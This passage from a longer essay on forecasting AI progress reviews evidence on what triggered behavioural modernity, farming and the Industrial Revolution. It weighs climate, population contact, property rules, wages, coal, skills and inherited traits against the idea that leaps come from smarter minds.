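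Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts later extended the search to nearly forty measures of technology, including the size of ships and the length of bridges. They again measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 2020 they had found ten that clearly exceeded a century. These included the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 far larger than any before it. The count does not show how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies in which people suspected one.

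Grace started the list to help forecast AI. If AI improves gradually, people can use its past rate of progress, or how quickly it is replacing workers, to estimate when it will reach human level. If it improves in jumps, those measures give much less warning.

But a jump of this kind, like printing, need not affect economic growth. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure as a passenger ship, and nuclear weapons transformed war without starting a new growth mode. By contrast, the Industrial Revolution at first raised productivity in England by only about 5 per cent a decade, but it led to the largest sustained rise in living standards on record.

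## What started the human takeoff and farming?

A cause of a transition can be a trigger or a precondition. A trigger is a change that came shortly before the transition and explains why it happened when it did. A precondition was necessary for the transition but may have been in place for a hundred thousand years. Better brains, larger societies and a more favorable climate could each have been either, and knowing when each one arose helps us work out which it was.

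### Large brains came long before modern tools

The brain sizes in this timeline are rough averages, and individuals varied a good deal.

| Years ago | Fossils and tools |
|---|---|
| 3 million | *Australopithecus*, with a brain of about 450 cm³, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's |
| 1.5 million | *Homo erectus*, about 850 cm³ |
| 500,000 | Later humans in Africa and Europe, about 1,200 cm³ |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* at Jebel Irhoud, within the modern range (today's average is about 1,350 cm³) |
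| 90,000 to 70,000 | Barbed bone points, engraved patterns and shell beads at a few African sites |
| 45,000 | Art, ornaments, musical instruments and specialised tools in Europe and western Asia |
| 11,500 | The first known farmers, in south-west Asia |

The brain growth that Yudkowsky takes as evidence of high returns to better brains had therefore nearly ended about 200,000 years before people made the bone points and beads. Archaeologists call the later habits "behavioural modernity" and disagree about why they took so long to appear.

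The palaeoanthropologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change to the brain about 50,000 years ago started the human takeoff. He wrote that the new behaviours "signal true evolutionary change as opposed to mere historical change", in a passage quoted by Stone Pages (2009), an archaeology news site. Skulls offer Klein some support, but they cannot settle the matter because a change in the brain's wiring need not alter its size or outline. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that early *Homo sapiens* had long, low braincases, and that the rounded modern shape developed gradually, reaching its present form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The dates overlap with Klein's, but the change looks much slower than the one he proposed.

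Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that people in Africa developed the supposedly new behaviours one by one over more than 200,000 years and later took them to other continents. On this view, there was no sudden revolution to explain. Their examples include barbed harpoon points from Katanda, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which are about 90,000 years old. Brooks and other colleagues later found that people at Olorgesailie in Kenya were using pigments and bringing in obsidian from tens of kilometres away about 300,000 years ago.

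This African record is patchy as well as gradual. Many of the new behaviours disappear between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and become common only from about 40,000 years ago. Evidently, people could have the brains needed to make the tools and still not make them.

Klein's mutation would also have had to reach everybody, because people already lived on several continents by about 50,000 years ago and their descendants everywhere can learn the same languages and skills. By the population genetics formula Yudkowsky uses, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 15,000 years to spread through a freely mixing population of 10,000. To spread in 5,000 years, it would need an advantage of about 9 per cent. That is possible if the change mattered as much as Klein thought, but scattered bands of foragers did not mix freely, so the advantage would have had to be even larger.

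### Whether more contact was enough

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a late change in the brain. They started from the model Henrich had used for Tasmania, in which people try to copy the most skilled person, usually fall short and occasionally do better. They simulated 100 small groups spread over a landscape, with some people moving between them, rather than one population. Children learned from a parent and could then learn from more skilled adults. Everyone started with a skill of 10, and a simulation counted as showing progress if average skill was above 10 after 100 generations.

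Skill rose further when the groups lived closer together. Once there were about 50 groups, adding more at the same density made little difference, so contact mattered more than the total number of people. Powell and colleagues then made one half of the landscape ten times as dense as the other. The denser half stayed more skilled, although people could cross the boundary. Letting people in one half move over longer distances had the same effect, because a newcomer may know something that nobody else in the group knows.

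To compare the model with the past, they used estimates of population density based on the genetic diversity of living people. These give an effective population of about 2,900 for Europe 45,000 years ago, or about one person per 3,000 square kilometres. (The number of people actually alive would have been larger.) They treated this density as the threshold for modern behaviour and worked out when other regions reached it.

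| Region | Reached Europe's density | Modern behaviour in the archaeological record |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45,000 years ago (set to match) | 45,000 years ago |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | 90,000 to 70,000, then lasting from about 40,000 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | About 45,000 |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | About 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | About 22,000 |

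The model's best result is its early date for Africa, which explains why the first signs appear there tens of thousands of years earlier than in Europe. Its dates for Asia are about 20,000 years too early. Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method overestimated early Asian populations, or that groups there had too little contact. Archaeologists have also excavated little of Asia, which may explain some of the gap. In 2024, researchers dated a cave painting on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi to at least 51,000 years ago.

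The threshold is very uncertain. The 95 per cent range for Europe's effective population runs from 280 to almost 16,000, and a different threshold would shift every other date in the table. The population estimates also show no decline in Africa when the new behaviours disappeared. A worsening climate may have broken up populations without leaving a clear genetic trace. Alternatively, *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) suggests that better weapons may have let African populations grow until they had killed too much of their prey, after which both population and technology declined.

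Dense populations also leave more objects for archaeologists to find, so some of the apparent progress could simply reflect better odds of discovery. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reject both Henrich's and Powell's models, and conclude that population size has not explained the changes in the archaeological record. The simulations still weaken Klein's argument because they show that a sudden burst of new tools can occur without any change in the brain, so the burst alone is not evidence of such a change. But they do not rule one out, and they start with a species that can already copy and improve complicated techniques.

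### What separates children from apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) investigated what that ability consists of. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tested skills for dealing with the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a suitable tool. Others tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

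The children and chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of the physical tests right, and the orangutans did somewhat worse. On the social tests the children scored about 74 per cent, roughly twice as high as either ape species. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube that held a reward. The children copied the method, while the apes mostly tried to break the tube or pull the contents out with their teeth. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that a generally better brain would have put the children ahead on both kinds of test.

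Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers chose children at an age when their physical skills roughly match a chimpanzee's, which partly explains the equal physical scores. The comparison therefore shows that humans develop social skills early, but not that humans and chimpanzees end up with the same general ability. The experimenters were also human, which may have made them easier for the children to follow.

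Cantlon and Piantadosi defend the general explanation in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that humans can store more information and pass it between parts of the mind faster, and that this improves language, tool use and social learning alike. Some of their best evidence comes from tasks with no social content. In one, the learner must work out that food is always under the odd one out of three objects. Monkeys needed about 3,500 attempts to get 90 per cent right, chimpanzees about 2,200, children aged three to five about 200 and six-year-olds fewer than 100. People can learn to recognise 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

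They think limited capacity could explain the apes' trouble with copying too. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could learn one or two steps of opening a puzzle box by watching, but only children copied all three. Learning by watching is also harder than practising alone because the learner has to keep up with the demonstrator.

A small increase in memory could produce a new kind of ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that looks for rules in strings of letters. A rule is useful only if it is shorter than the string it describes. When the model's memory held fewer than four or five letters, it almost never found such a rule and could only memorise the strings. With slightly more memory, it began to find patterns that it could extend to new cases.

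If that is how human thinking developed, gradual brain growth could have had an abrupt effect. But neither comparison shows when the change happened, because a better memory or a talent for copying could have appeared at any point since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees more than six million years ago. The brain sizes make an early date more likely, since most of the growth had happened by 300,000 years ago.

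In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd describe a two-stage process in which humans evolved the capacity for cumulative culture over several hundred thousand years, but built large, complex societies only after the Ice Age. Farming made most of those societies possible, so studying it is the best way to find out what people with modern brains still lacked.

### Farming began at least seven times

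Archaeologists generally accept that farming began independently in at least seven places: south-west Asia, northern China, southern China, Africa south of the Sahara, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. New Guinea and the Amazon may bring the number to nine. Farming began first in south-west Asia, about 11,500 years ago, and last in eastern North America, between 6,000 and 4,500 years ago. In Mexico people grew squash about 10,000 years ago but still lived mostly by hunting and gathering for thousands of years afterwards.

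Each region started with its own plants and had no farming neighbours to copy. In eastern North America, for example, people grew sunflowers, marsh elder and a local squash for thousands of years before maize arrived from Mexico.

Ignorance of plants probably did not delay farming, since foragers have to know a great deal about them. People gathered wild barley about 23,000 years ago at Ohalo, a camp by the Sea of Galilee, and some archaeologists suspect from the weeds among the remains that they also tried planting it. It is hard to explain why nobody made a living from crops for another ten thousand years or more, and why people on different continents then did.

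### A climate steady enough for crops

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that the Ice Age climate made farming impossible. The climate was unstable as well as cold. Greenland ice cores, which record changes lasting little more than a decade, show that temperatures repeatedly rose and fell sharply. Off California, sea temperatures varied by about 8°C during the last Ice Age, compared with about 2°C since. The air also held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million against 250 when the warm period began, so plants grew more slowly.

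Even today, weather may destroy around a tenth of a country's crops. In the Ice Age, droughts and floods as severe as those farmers now face once a century might have come once a decade. Foragers could switch to whichever plants had done well that year, but whenever the climate changed, farmers would have lost a crop they had spent generations improving.

In south-west Asia, the way people lived changed with the climate. When it became warmer and steadier about 14,500 years ago, a people called the Natufians settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. The cold returned about 12,900 years ago, and many of them went back to a wandering life. Farming followed soon after the climate steadied again, about 11,600 years ago. Some archaeologists think the cold spell drove the Natufians to plant crops, but about 15 similar climate swings earlier in the Ice Age had not led to farming anywhere.

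A steadier climate explains why farming became possible, but not why anyone took it up. Richerson and colleagues add that farming was bound to replace foraging in the long run, because an area of land can support more farmers than foragers, and the larger group can usually push the smaller one out. This competition is a better explanation for the spread of farming than for its beginnings, when yields were low and there were few farmers. The theory also has to account for why some societies took up farming much later than others in the same steady climate. People of the Jōmon culture in Japan lived in villages and made large amounts of pottery 11,000 years ago, but relied mainly on wild food until rice arrived about 2,500 years ago.

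### Population pressure came too early

A popular older explanation, which the archaeologist Mark Cohen set out in 1977, is that people slowly filled the world until hunting and gathering could no longer feed them. Richerson and colleagues test it with a standard formula for a population with limited food:

growth rate of population = *r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the population, *K* is the largest population the land can feed and *r* is the growth rate when food is plentiful. Growth slows as *N* approaches *K* and stops when it gets there. If *r* is 1 per cent a year and the population starts at a hundredth of its limit, it reaches 99 per cent of the limit in about 920 years. At that rate, even 10,000 people in an Old World with room for 100 million foragers would have filled it in about 1,400 years.

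Modern humans existed for at least 30,000 years before farming began, so if population pressure alone could cause farming, it should have done so far earlier. Better techniques for getting food would have relieved the pressure only briefly, because population soon catches up with the extra food. Hunger may well have made people willing to try crops, but they must have been hungry many times before without starting to farm.

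A similar objection applies to the idea that people simply needed time to get to know their plants. People in south-west Asia went from ordinary foraging to farming villages in about 4,000 years, yet they had made little progress in the previous 30,000.

### Storing food for the winter

Matranga's *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) proposes a different climatic trigger, which also explains why people accepted a worse diet. Early farmers were shorter than foragers and had more diseased joints, so farming seems to have brought more work and less food.

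Stronger seasons triggered the human takeoff and farming. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt gave the Northern Hemisphere greater differences between summer and winter sunlight 12,000 years ago than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. These changes also helped melt the ice. In the tropics, where temperatures vary little, the contrast was between wet and dry seasons.

In Matranga's model, a band of foragers has access to a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in summer and 1 − σ in winter. The valley provides nothing in summer and 1 − σ + γ in winter, slightly more than the hill. The band can move between them with the seasons, or stay on the hill and store the summer surplus for winter. It judges each way of life by multiplying the food it eats in summer by the food it eats in winter, so a very hungry winter lowers the result a lot even if the summer is good.

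Suppose γ is 0.2. If the seasons are mild, with σ at 0.3, a band that moves eats 1.3 units of food in one season and 0.9 in the next, a product of 1.17. A band that stays eats 1 unit in each season, a product of 1, so moving is better. If σ rises to 0.7, a band that moves eats 1.7 units and then 0.5, and the product falls to 0.85. Staying is now better, even though it provides 2 units a year instead of 2.2. People who live beside a granary all year can tend the plants around it, which makes farming a much smaller step.

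Evidence from skeletons fits this account well. When a child starts growing again after a period of hunger, a line forms in the long bones. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimetres in height and had 11 lines each. The first farmers there were about three centimetres shorter but had only four. Five of the seven places with similar counts showed a marked fall in the number of lines. The Natufians had also become shorter when they settled, before cereals were their main food.

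Matranga also checked four predictions against each of the seven origins: that seasons grew stronger beforehand, that people settled before they farmed, that they stored food before they farmed, and that heavy storage came only after settling. The evidence supported the predictions in 22 of the 28 checks. In Mexico, one of the exceptions, people grew some crops before they settled or stored much food.

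His statistical estimates support the same conclusion. In a simulation of past climates, an average place where summer and winter were equally warm had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of inventing farming in any 500 years. The chance rose to 1 in 2,600 with a difference of 12°C between the seasons, and to 1 in 77 with a difference of 33°C. These figures rest on only seven inventions, so they are much less precise than they look. When Matranga left out places that never adopted farming, seasons no longer reliably predicted its invention, though they still predicted when people settled. Across 750 sites he studied in Europe and western Asia, farming generally spread sooner to places with stronger seasons. This larger sample is reassuring, but it shows why people copied farming rather than why they invented it.

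Matranga's theory can explain two things that a warmer climate alone cannot: why farming did not begin during the Ice Age in the parts of the tropics that were warm enough for crops, and why it did not begin in southern lands such as New Zealand and Argentina, which now have climates much like those where it did. None of these places had the same sharp rise in seasonal contrast. Richerson and colleagues could reply that Ice Age rainfall was erratic in the tropics and carbon dioxide was low everywhere. The two theories are compatible, because stored food and planted crops are both more useful when next year resembles this one.

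### Who owned the harvest

Farming also posed a problem inside the group, which neither climate theory addresses. Most foragers shared their food widely, and successful hunters could expect others to share with them in return. Someone who cleared land, planted it and guarded it for months would have had to share the harvest with people who had done none of the work. Bowles and Choi (2013), in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, argue that farming therefore required new rules of ownership.

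Higher productivity probably did not solve the problem. The first farmers almost certainly produced no more food per hour than foragers did, according to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works.

The new property rules would have been hard to establish without farming, because wild deer and scattered berries are harder to claim and defend than a field, a house or a tame goat. Farming and private property therefore depended on each other. In simulations by Bowles and Choi, both usually failed to take hold, but occasionally they appeared in the same group and then spread.

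*The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (2019) offers a more likely starting point. A few settled groups of foragers seem to have recognised private possessions already, perhaps because they lived near rich, concentrated wild food. Farming would have made sense to them earlier than to anyone else. This might also explain why the people of California, who had a suitable climate and depended heavily on stored acorns, never took up farming for themselves.

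The property theory relies on climate to explain when farming began around the world. It is also hard to test, because archaeologists can find granaries but seldom evidence of who was allowed to eat from them. But it fits well with Matranga's account, in which stronger seasons led people to settle and store food, which gave them something worth owning.

### Why a cleverer brain was probably not the trigger

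None of these explanations of farming requires a change in the brain, and the dates make such a change unlikely. The ancestors of Africa's first farmers had separated from those of the first farmers elsewhere by about 50,000 years ago. Any mutation that all the first farmers inherited must therefore be at least that old, nearly 40,000 years older than the first farms. Otherwise, similar mutations must have arisen separately in different parts of the world and all led to farming within about 7,000 years, after none had done so in the previous 40,000. A change in climate could have affected all these regions at once.

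Cognitive capacity could still have been a precondition. People developed farming by learning, within a few thousand years and with dozens of different plants, and nothing suggests that a chimpanzee could do the same in any climate. Farming doesn't always require a large brain, since leafcutter ants and their relatives have grown fungus for tens of millions of years, but the ants' methods evolved along with their bodies.

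The previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, offers the best test of the precondition. Some climate records show that it had roughly 10,000 steady years. After the last Ice Age, that was long enough for people in most of the world to take up farming. Carbon dioxide was plentiful, and the Earth's orbit made northern seasons even more extreme than they were 12,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* was living in Africa with a brain of modern size, but as far as anyone knows, nobody farmed.

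Richerson and colleagues thought it very likely that people were not yet mentally or culturally capable of farming. They based this partly on the belief that everyone then behaved in an archaic way, but the pigments and traded obsidian from Kenya have since made that less certain. People may have had the mental ability to farm but too few contacts and too little inherited technique to do it. Other records suggest that the climate was less steady than it is now, in which case the period is not a fair test.

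Smarter foragers would have started farming more than 100,000 years earlier if limited intelligence was the obstacle. But if the obstacle was an unstable climate, they would have gained little from planting crops until the climate stabilized.

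## What started the Industrial Revolution?

In the 1750s Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton a year, while spinners in Bengal turned about 85 million pounds into yarn by hand, according to *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen, 2007). In the nineteenth century British mills outcompeted every other producer. An explanation of the Industrial Revolution has to account for why Britain industrialized when much larger producers did not, and why it did so in the late eighteenth century. The main explanations differ on what had changed.

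| Explanation | What changed | Why Britain | Why then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Allen | Incentives and energy | High wages and cheap coal | Wages had been rising relative to the cost of machinery since about 1600 |
| Kenneth Pomeranz | Energy and land | Coal near the workshops, and colonies overseas | Both relieved a shortage of land |
| Douglass North and Barry Weingast; Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson | Incentives, through institutions | Parliament limited the Crown | After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 |
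| Joel Mokyr | Shared knowledge | Scholars and skilled artisans learned from each other | After the Scientific Revolution and during the Enlightenment |
| Gregory Clark | Individual ability and habits | Richer families had more surviving children | After centuries of gradual change |

The essay *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* compares innovation to a product with supply and demand. Mokyr explains why Britain could supply so many inventions, and Allen explains why people there wanted to use them.

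### What a jenny was worth to a spinner

James Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver from Lancashire, built the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. One wheel turned a row of spindles, and a sliding bar drew out the fibres, so one woman could spin many threads at once. The machine needed no new science. Hargreaves seems to have spent about three years getting it to work, and Allen doubts that the project cost more than £500. He therefore asks why anyone thought developing it was worth the money.

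His answer is the return that a spinner would have earned by buying a jenny for use at home. He solves this equation for *r*, adding up the right-hand side over the ten years that a jenny lasted:

price of a jenny = sum of (*w* × *L* − *m*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *w* is a full day's pay, *L* is the days of work the jenny saves each year, *m* is the yearly cost of upkeep and *t* is the year. Allen assumes that women spun for 40 per cent of a full day on 250 days a year, which comes to 100 full days. If a jenny tripled what a woman could spin in an hour, it saved two-thirds of that time, or about 67 days.

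| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny with 24 spindles | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Full day's pay | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days of pay | 134 | 311 |
| Value of the work saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Upkeep each year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Yearly return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15 per cent, so the jenny was a good investment in England but a poor one in France. Allen estimates a return of −5.2 per cent in India, where a spinner would have recovered only about three-quarters of the price in ten years. He warns that the Indian figure is conjecture, because he had to estimate both the price of a jenny and women's pay. When he varies the hours worked and the gain in output, the return ranges from 12 to 59 per cent in England but never rises much above 15 per cent in France or 7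 per cent in India.

The spread of the spinning jenny fits this explanation. British spinners reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories. Its government had been promoting the machine since 1771, when an official sent his son to Lancashire to get one.

Allen applies similar reasoning to coal. The first practical steam engines used so much fuel that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Engineers then spent decades making them more efficient, until the engines were worth running even where coal was expensive. A country without cheap coal would have had little reason to use the inefficient early versions.

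### How much spinners earned

The calculation depends heavily on spinners' wages, and Allen took his figure from Arthur Young, a travelling writer on agriculture. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider collected wage records from account books, workhouses and charities, as well as reports from writers like Young. Most spinners earned only 3 or 4 pence a day, and their pay rose little before the jenny appeared. Account books recorded wages about a third lower than outside observers reported for the same year, fibre and type of worker.

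If English spinners earned 4 pence a day, the English return in Allen's equation falls from 38 to about 17 per cent. At 3 pence it is about 6 per cent, and the jenny no longer looks worth buying. But Young is also the source for French pay. If he exaggerated wages in both countries by a third, the return would be about 19 per cent in England and negative in France. The criticism therefore weakens Allen's claim that the jenny was very profitable in England more than his claim that it was less profitable in France. Nobody has yet collected comparable records of what French spinners were paid.

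In his reply, Allen agrees that spinners earned very little, but says that the incentive to mechanise depended on the cost of an hour's work, and the records rarely include hours. Humphries and Schneider answer in *Losing the Thread* that merchants paid by the pound of yarn and had no reason to care how long the spinning took. With more than 1,500 additional observations, they still find no rise in these piece rates that could explain the timing of the invention. Hours would matter to a spinner deciding whether to buy a jenny, as in Allen's calculation, but much less to a merchant paying for its development.

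Allen also assumes that a woman with a jenny would spin as much yarn as before and work fewer hours. *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2011) finds that without this assumption the jenny was profitable in France too. With the inputs in the table, a French spinner who kept working the same hours would have produced extra yarn worth 1,800 sous a year, a return of over 50 per cent. But she would have needed buyers for three times as much yarn, and in a separate paper Gragnolati and colleagues argue that for some time only England had a large enough market. Incentives could therefore still explain why the jenny spread in England, even if high wages were only one of them.

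### Coal, cotton and land

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest part of China, around the lower Yangzi, was about as prosperous as England until the middle of the eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its workshops and could import land-intensive goods from the Americas, many of them produced by enslaved people. China's largest coalfields were in the north, far from the Yangzi. The mines there also tended to be dry, so miners had less need for the pumps from which the steam engine developed.

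Pomeranz estimated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all its crop and grazing land. This is good evidence that the colonies and former colonies helped the cotton industry grow so large. They explain its beginnings less well, because American cotton became plentiful only after the invention of the cotton gin in 1793, almost thirty years after the spinning jenny. Later wage comparisons, including some by Allen, also suggest that Chinese workers already earned much less than London workers by the eighteenth century.

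### Parliament and property

North and Weingast argued in 1989 that the Glorious Revolution made investment safer. Once Parliament controlled taxes and spending, the Crown could no longer easily seize property or refuse to repay its debts. The government paid 14 per cent interest on a loan in 1693 and about 3 per cent in 1739. Acemoglu and Robinson argue more broadly that economies keep growing only where many people can profit from new ideas and no elite is strong enough to block them. With Simon Johnson, they argued in 2005 that Atlantic trade had enriched English and Dutch merchants, who used their wealth to limit royal power.

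Cheaper government borrowing did not necessarily make it easier to finance a workshop. Gregory Clark found that returns on land and private loans hardly changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure. English productivity had also begun to grow well before then, around 1600. Hargreaves got little protection from the law. Mobs destroyed his jennies several times, and his lawyer told him that his patent would not hold up because he had sold some jennies before applying for it.

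A stable state with limited powers may still have been a precondition for industry, but it was probably not the trigger, because the political change came more than seventy years before the famous machines. The Dutch Republic is also a difficult case for this theory, since it had powerful merchants and limited government but did not industrialise first. Allen argues that nobody invented the jenny there, despite high Dutch wages, because the country had no cotton industry to use it.

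### Knowing that and knowing how

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which describes how nature works, and prescriptive knowledge, which describes how to make or do something. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly knew that a technique worked but not why, so they had little idea how to improve it and wasted effort on impossible projects such as perpetual motion. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on careful measurement and repeatable experiments. Their findings helped engineers. The steam engine, for example, drew on new research on air pressure and vacuums. Better instruments and machines in turn helped scientists.

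This account won Mokyr half of the 2025 economics prize, "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). According to *From stagnation to sustained growth*, the committee credited him with identifying three: exchange between the two kinds of knowledge, a supply of artisans who could turn designs into working products, and a society open to change. New technology threatens people who depend on the old, and Parliament gave rival interests a place to compromise.

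Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their 1992 mathematical model of creative destruction. In the model, a firm invests in research to develop a better product, earns high profits for a while, and then loses its market to a firm with an even better one. The model explains how an innovating economy can grow steadily while individual firms fail all the time, but not why Britain became the first such economy.

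Mokyr's theory also explains continued growth better than it explains the first machines. One of the committee's examples of science helping industry, the use of oxygen to remove carbon from molten iron, made steel cheap only from the 1850s. Allen objects that Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny without any help from science and did not move in the educated circles Mokyr describes. He concedes that the example of one inventor cannot refute the theory.

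Most later machines were harder to build. The metal rollers and gears in Richard Arkwright's water frame, another spinning machine, had to fit together precisely, and cotton firms hired so many clockmakers that London ran short of them. In *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022) emphasise the makers of navigation and surveying instruments. These craftsmen had learned practical mathematics for their trade, and their skills were just as useful for building machinery.

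### Mechanics in 41 counties

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) tested several of these explanations by asking why industry grew in some English counties and declined in others. The figures here come from their 2020 draft. They measured industrialisation mainly by the share of men working in textiles in 1831. No survey of skills exists for the eighteenth century, so they used the 1851 census to find men in their sixties working as mechanics or toolmakers. Most of these men had probably started their apprenticeships in the 1790s, in the county where they were born.

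The share of a county's men who worked in textiles depended mainly on mechanical skill, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets. Together with distance to coal, water power and latitude, these factors explained about 70 per cent of the variation between counties. Other things being equal, the share was about 21 per cent higher in a county with 10 per cent more mechanics, and about 44 per cent lower in a county with 10 per cent higher wages. Literacy, banks, water power and distance to coal added almost nothing to the explanation. Gloucestershire had the leading woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but few mechanics, and by 1851 it had lost its lead to West Yorkshire.

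New mills could have attracted mechanics, in which case skill would be a result of industry. Kelly and colleagues therefore looked at the fees for watchmaking apprenticeships between 1750 and 1780. Fees should have been low where many masters competed for apprentices, and counties with low fees did have more mechanics later. When they used only the differences in skill that these fees predicted, the estimated effect of skill on industry was at least as large, though less precise. They also found that mechanical skill did not predict the location of trades that had barely mechanised, such as shoemaking and woodworking.

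Kelly and colleagues conclude that high wages did not drive mechanisation. Between the 1760s and 1830s, wages rose by 80 to 90 per cent in the new industrial counties and by 15 to 25 per cent in farming counties, so high wages in the industrial counties look more like a result of industry than a cause. However, Allen's argument compares Britain with other countries. A mill owner could have had good reason to replace expensive British labour with machines and still have built the mill in a part of Britain where wages were lower.

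Comparing counties is also little help in assessing causes that all of them shared, such as Parliament and the colonies. It does suggest that coal mattered early on because it had helped to create a skilled workforce. Most early textile machinery used water or muscle power, so a spinning mill gained little from being near a coalfield. But cheap coal had provided heat for metalworking for centuries, and counties near coal had more mechanics.

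The skills took a long time to build up. Mokyr credits British apprenticeship, which guilds controlled less tightly than elsewhere in Europe. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid trace the location of English industry back to the Middle Ages, when places with watermills needed skilled craftsmen to build and repair the mills.

### Whether people themselves had changed

Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) comes closest to explaining the Industrial Revolution by a change in human capacity. English wills from around 1600 show that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were not enough well-paid positions for all these children, so many moved down the social scale. Clark argues that they took with them the traits that had made their parents successful, such as patience and a willingness to work hard, and that these traits gradually spread through the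 population. He leaves open whether children inherited them through genes or upbringing, but considers genes a serious possibility.

He also points out that interest rates and violence fell over these centuries while literacy rose, as one would expect if people were becoming more patient and disciplined. In an earlier study he found that one New England cotton worker in 1910 did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan, where mills had much the same machines. In 2023 he published records of over 400,000 English people going back to 1600. Relatives, even distant cousins, resembled each other in social status about as much as a simple genetic model predicts.

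The wills are good evidence that the rich had more surviving children, but much weaker evidence that inherited traits made them rich. Families also pass on money, connections and training, which can give relatives similar status. Interest rates fall when lending becomes safer, even if nobody becomes more patient. In the county study, literacy did not predict where the textile industry grew.

A rough calculation with illustrative inputs suggests that Clark's selection mechanism could have had a modest effect over five or six centuries. Suppose that parents, counted once for each surviving child, were 0.05 standard deviations above average in some useful trait, and that children inherited 40 per cent of the difference. The average would then rise by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, or 0.4 over twenty generations. For men's height, that would be about three centimetres. Such a gradual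 effect would not explain why cotton spinning changed within a few decades.

Clark has more trouble explaining how quickly other countries caught up. Japan began to industrialise in earnest after 1868, and by the mid-1930s it exported more cotton cloth than Britain. Japanese workers had been among the least productive in his comparison for 1910, and their genes cannot have changed much in 25 years. Clark can reply that Japan had its own long history of selection in a settled farming society, but the large gap in 1910 must still have come mostly from things people could learn or reorganise.

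### Would more researchers have been enough?

If a shortage of useful knowledge had held back eighteenth-century economies, a large supply of artificial researchers might have started the Industrial Revolution much earlier. The 2025 prize committee similarly suggests that AI could strengthen the exchange between Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge today. This is a reasonable application of his theory, but the committee does not estimate how large the effect would be.

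The French had the jenny's finished design from 1771 and did not have to pay to develop it, but few people used it over the next two decades. More researchers would not have changed that unless they had found a cheaper machine or one better suited to French conditions. Engineers eventually produced such machines by improving Samuel Crompton's mule, which combined the jenny with Arkwright's rollers. By 1850, improved mules were profitable in many countries where the jenny had not been. So even on Allen's theory, abundant research labour could have brought industry to low-wage countries sooner, though it would not have made the first machines profitable there.

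France also had excellent designers. Jacques de Vaucanson built an advanced metalworking lathe around 1750, forty years before similar ones appeared in Britain and America, but nobody in France developed it further. Kelly and colleagues consider French engineers far ahead of the British in scientific knowledge. Britain's advantage was its workers who could make the parts. James Watt, who greatly improved the steam engine, named "smith-work" as the main obstacle to building his engines. Abundant artificial researchers would have faced the same obstacle, and would face it now in any field where building and testing a design takes scarce skills. The obstacle is much weaker in software, where a working design is very nearly the finished product. It would also weaken in manufacturing if AI systems learned to do the skilled work of making parts.

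Research could also have partly relieved a shortage of energy. Steam pumps let miners reach deeper coal, and British coal output grew about fourteenfold in a century. But no invention could have made Dutch coal deposits as plentiful and easy to reach as Britain's, given French spinners a larger market, or stopped mobs from attacking spinning jennies.

Britain had an unusual combination of skills, coal, markets and political institutions. Historians cannot measure how much each contributed, because the first industrialisation happened only once. The evidence makes it unlikely that a rise in individual ability was the trigger. The Industrial Revolution, the largest acceleration in the economic record, is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that leaps come from smarter minds. Nor is it evidence that smarter minds would have made little difference, because no eighteenth-century country had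 them.

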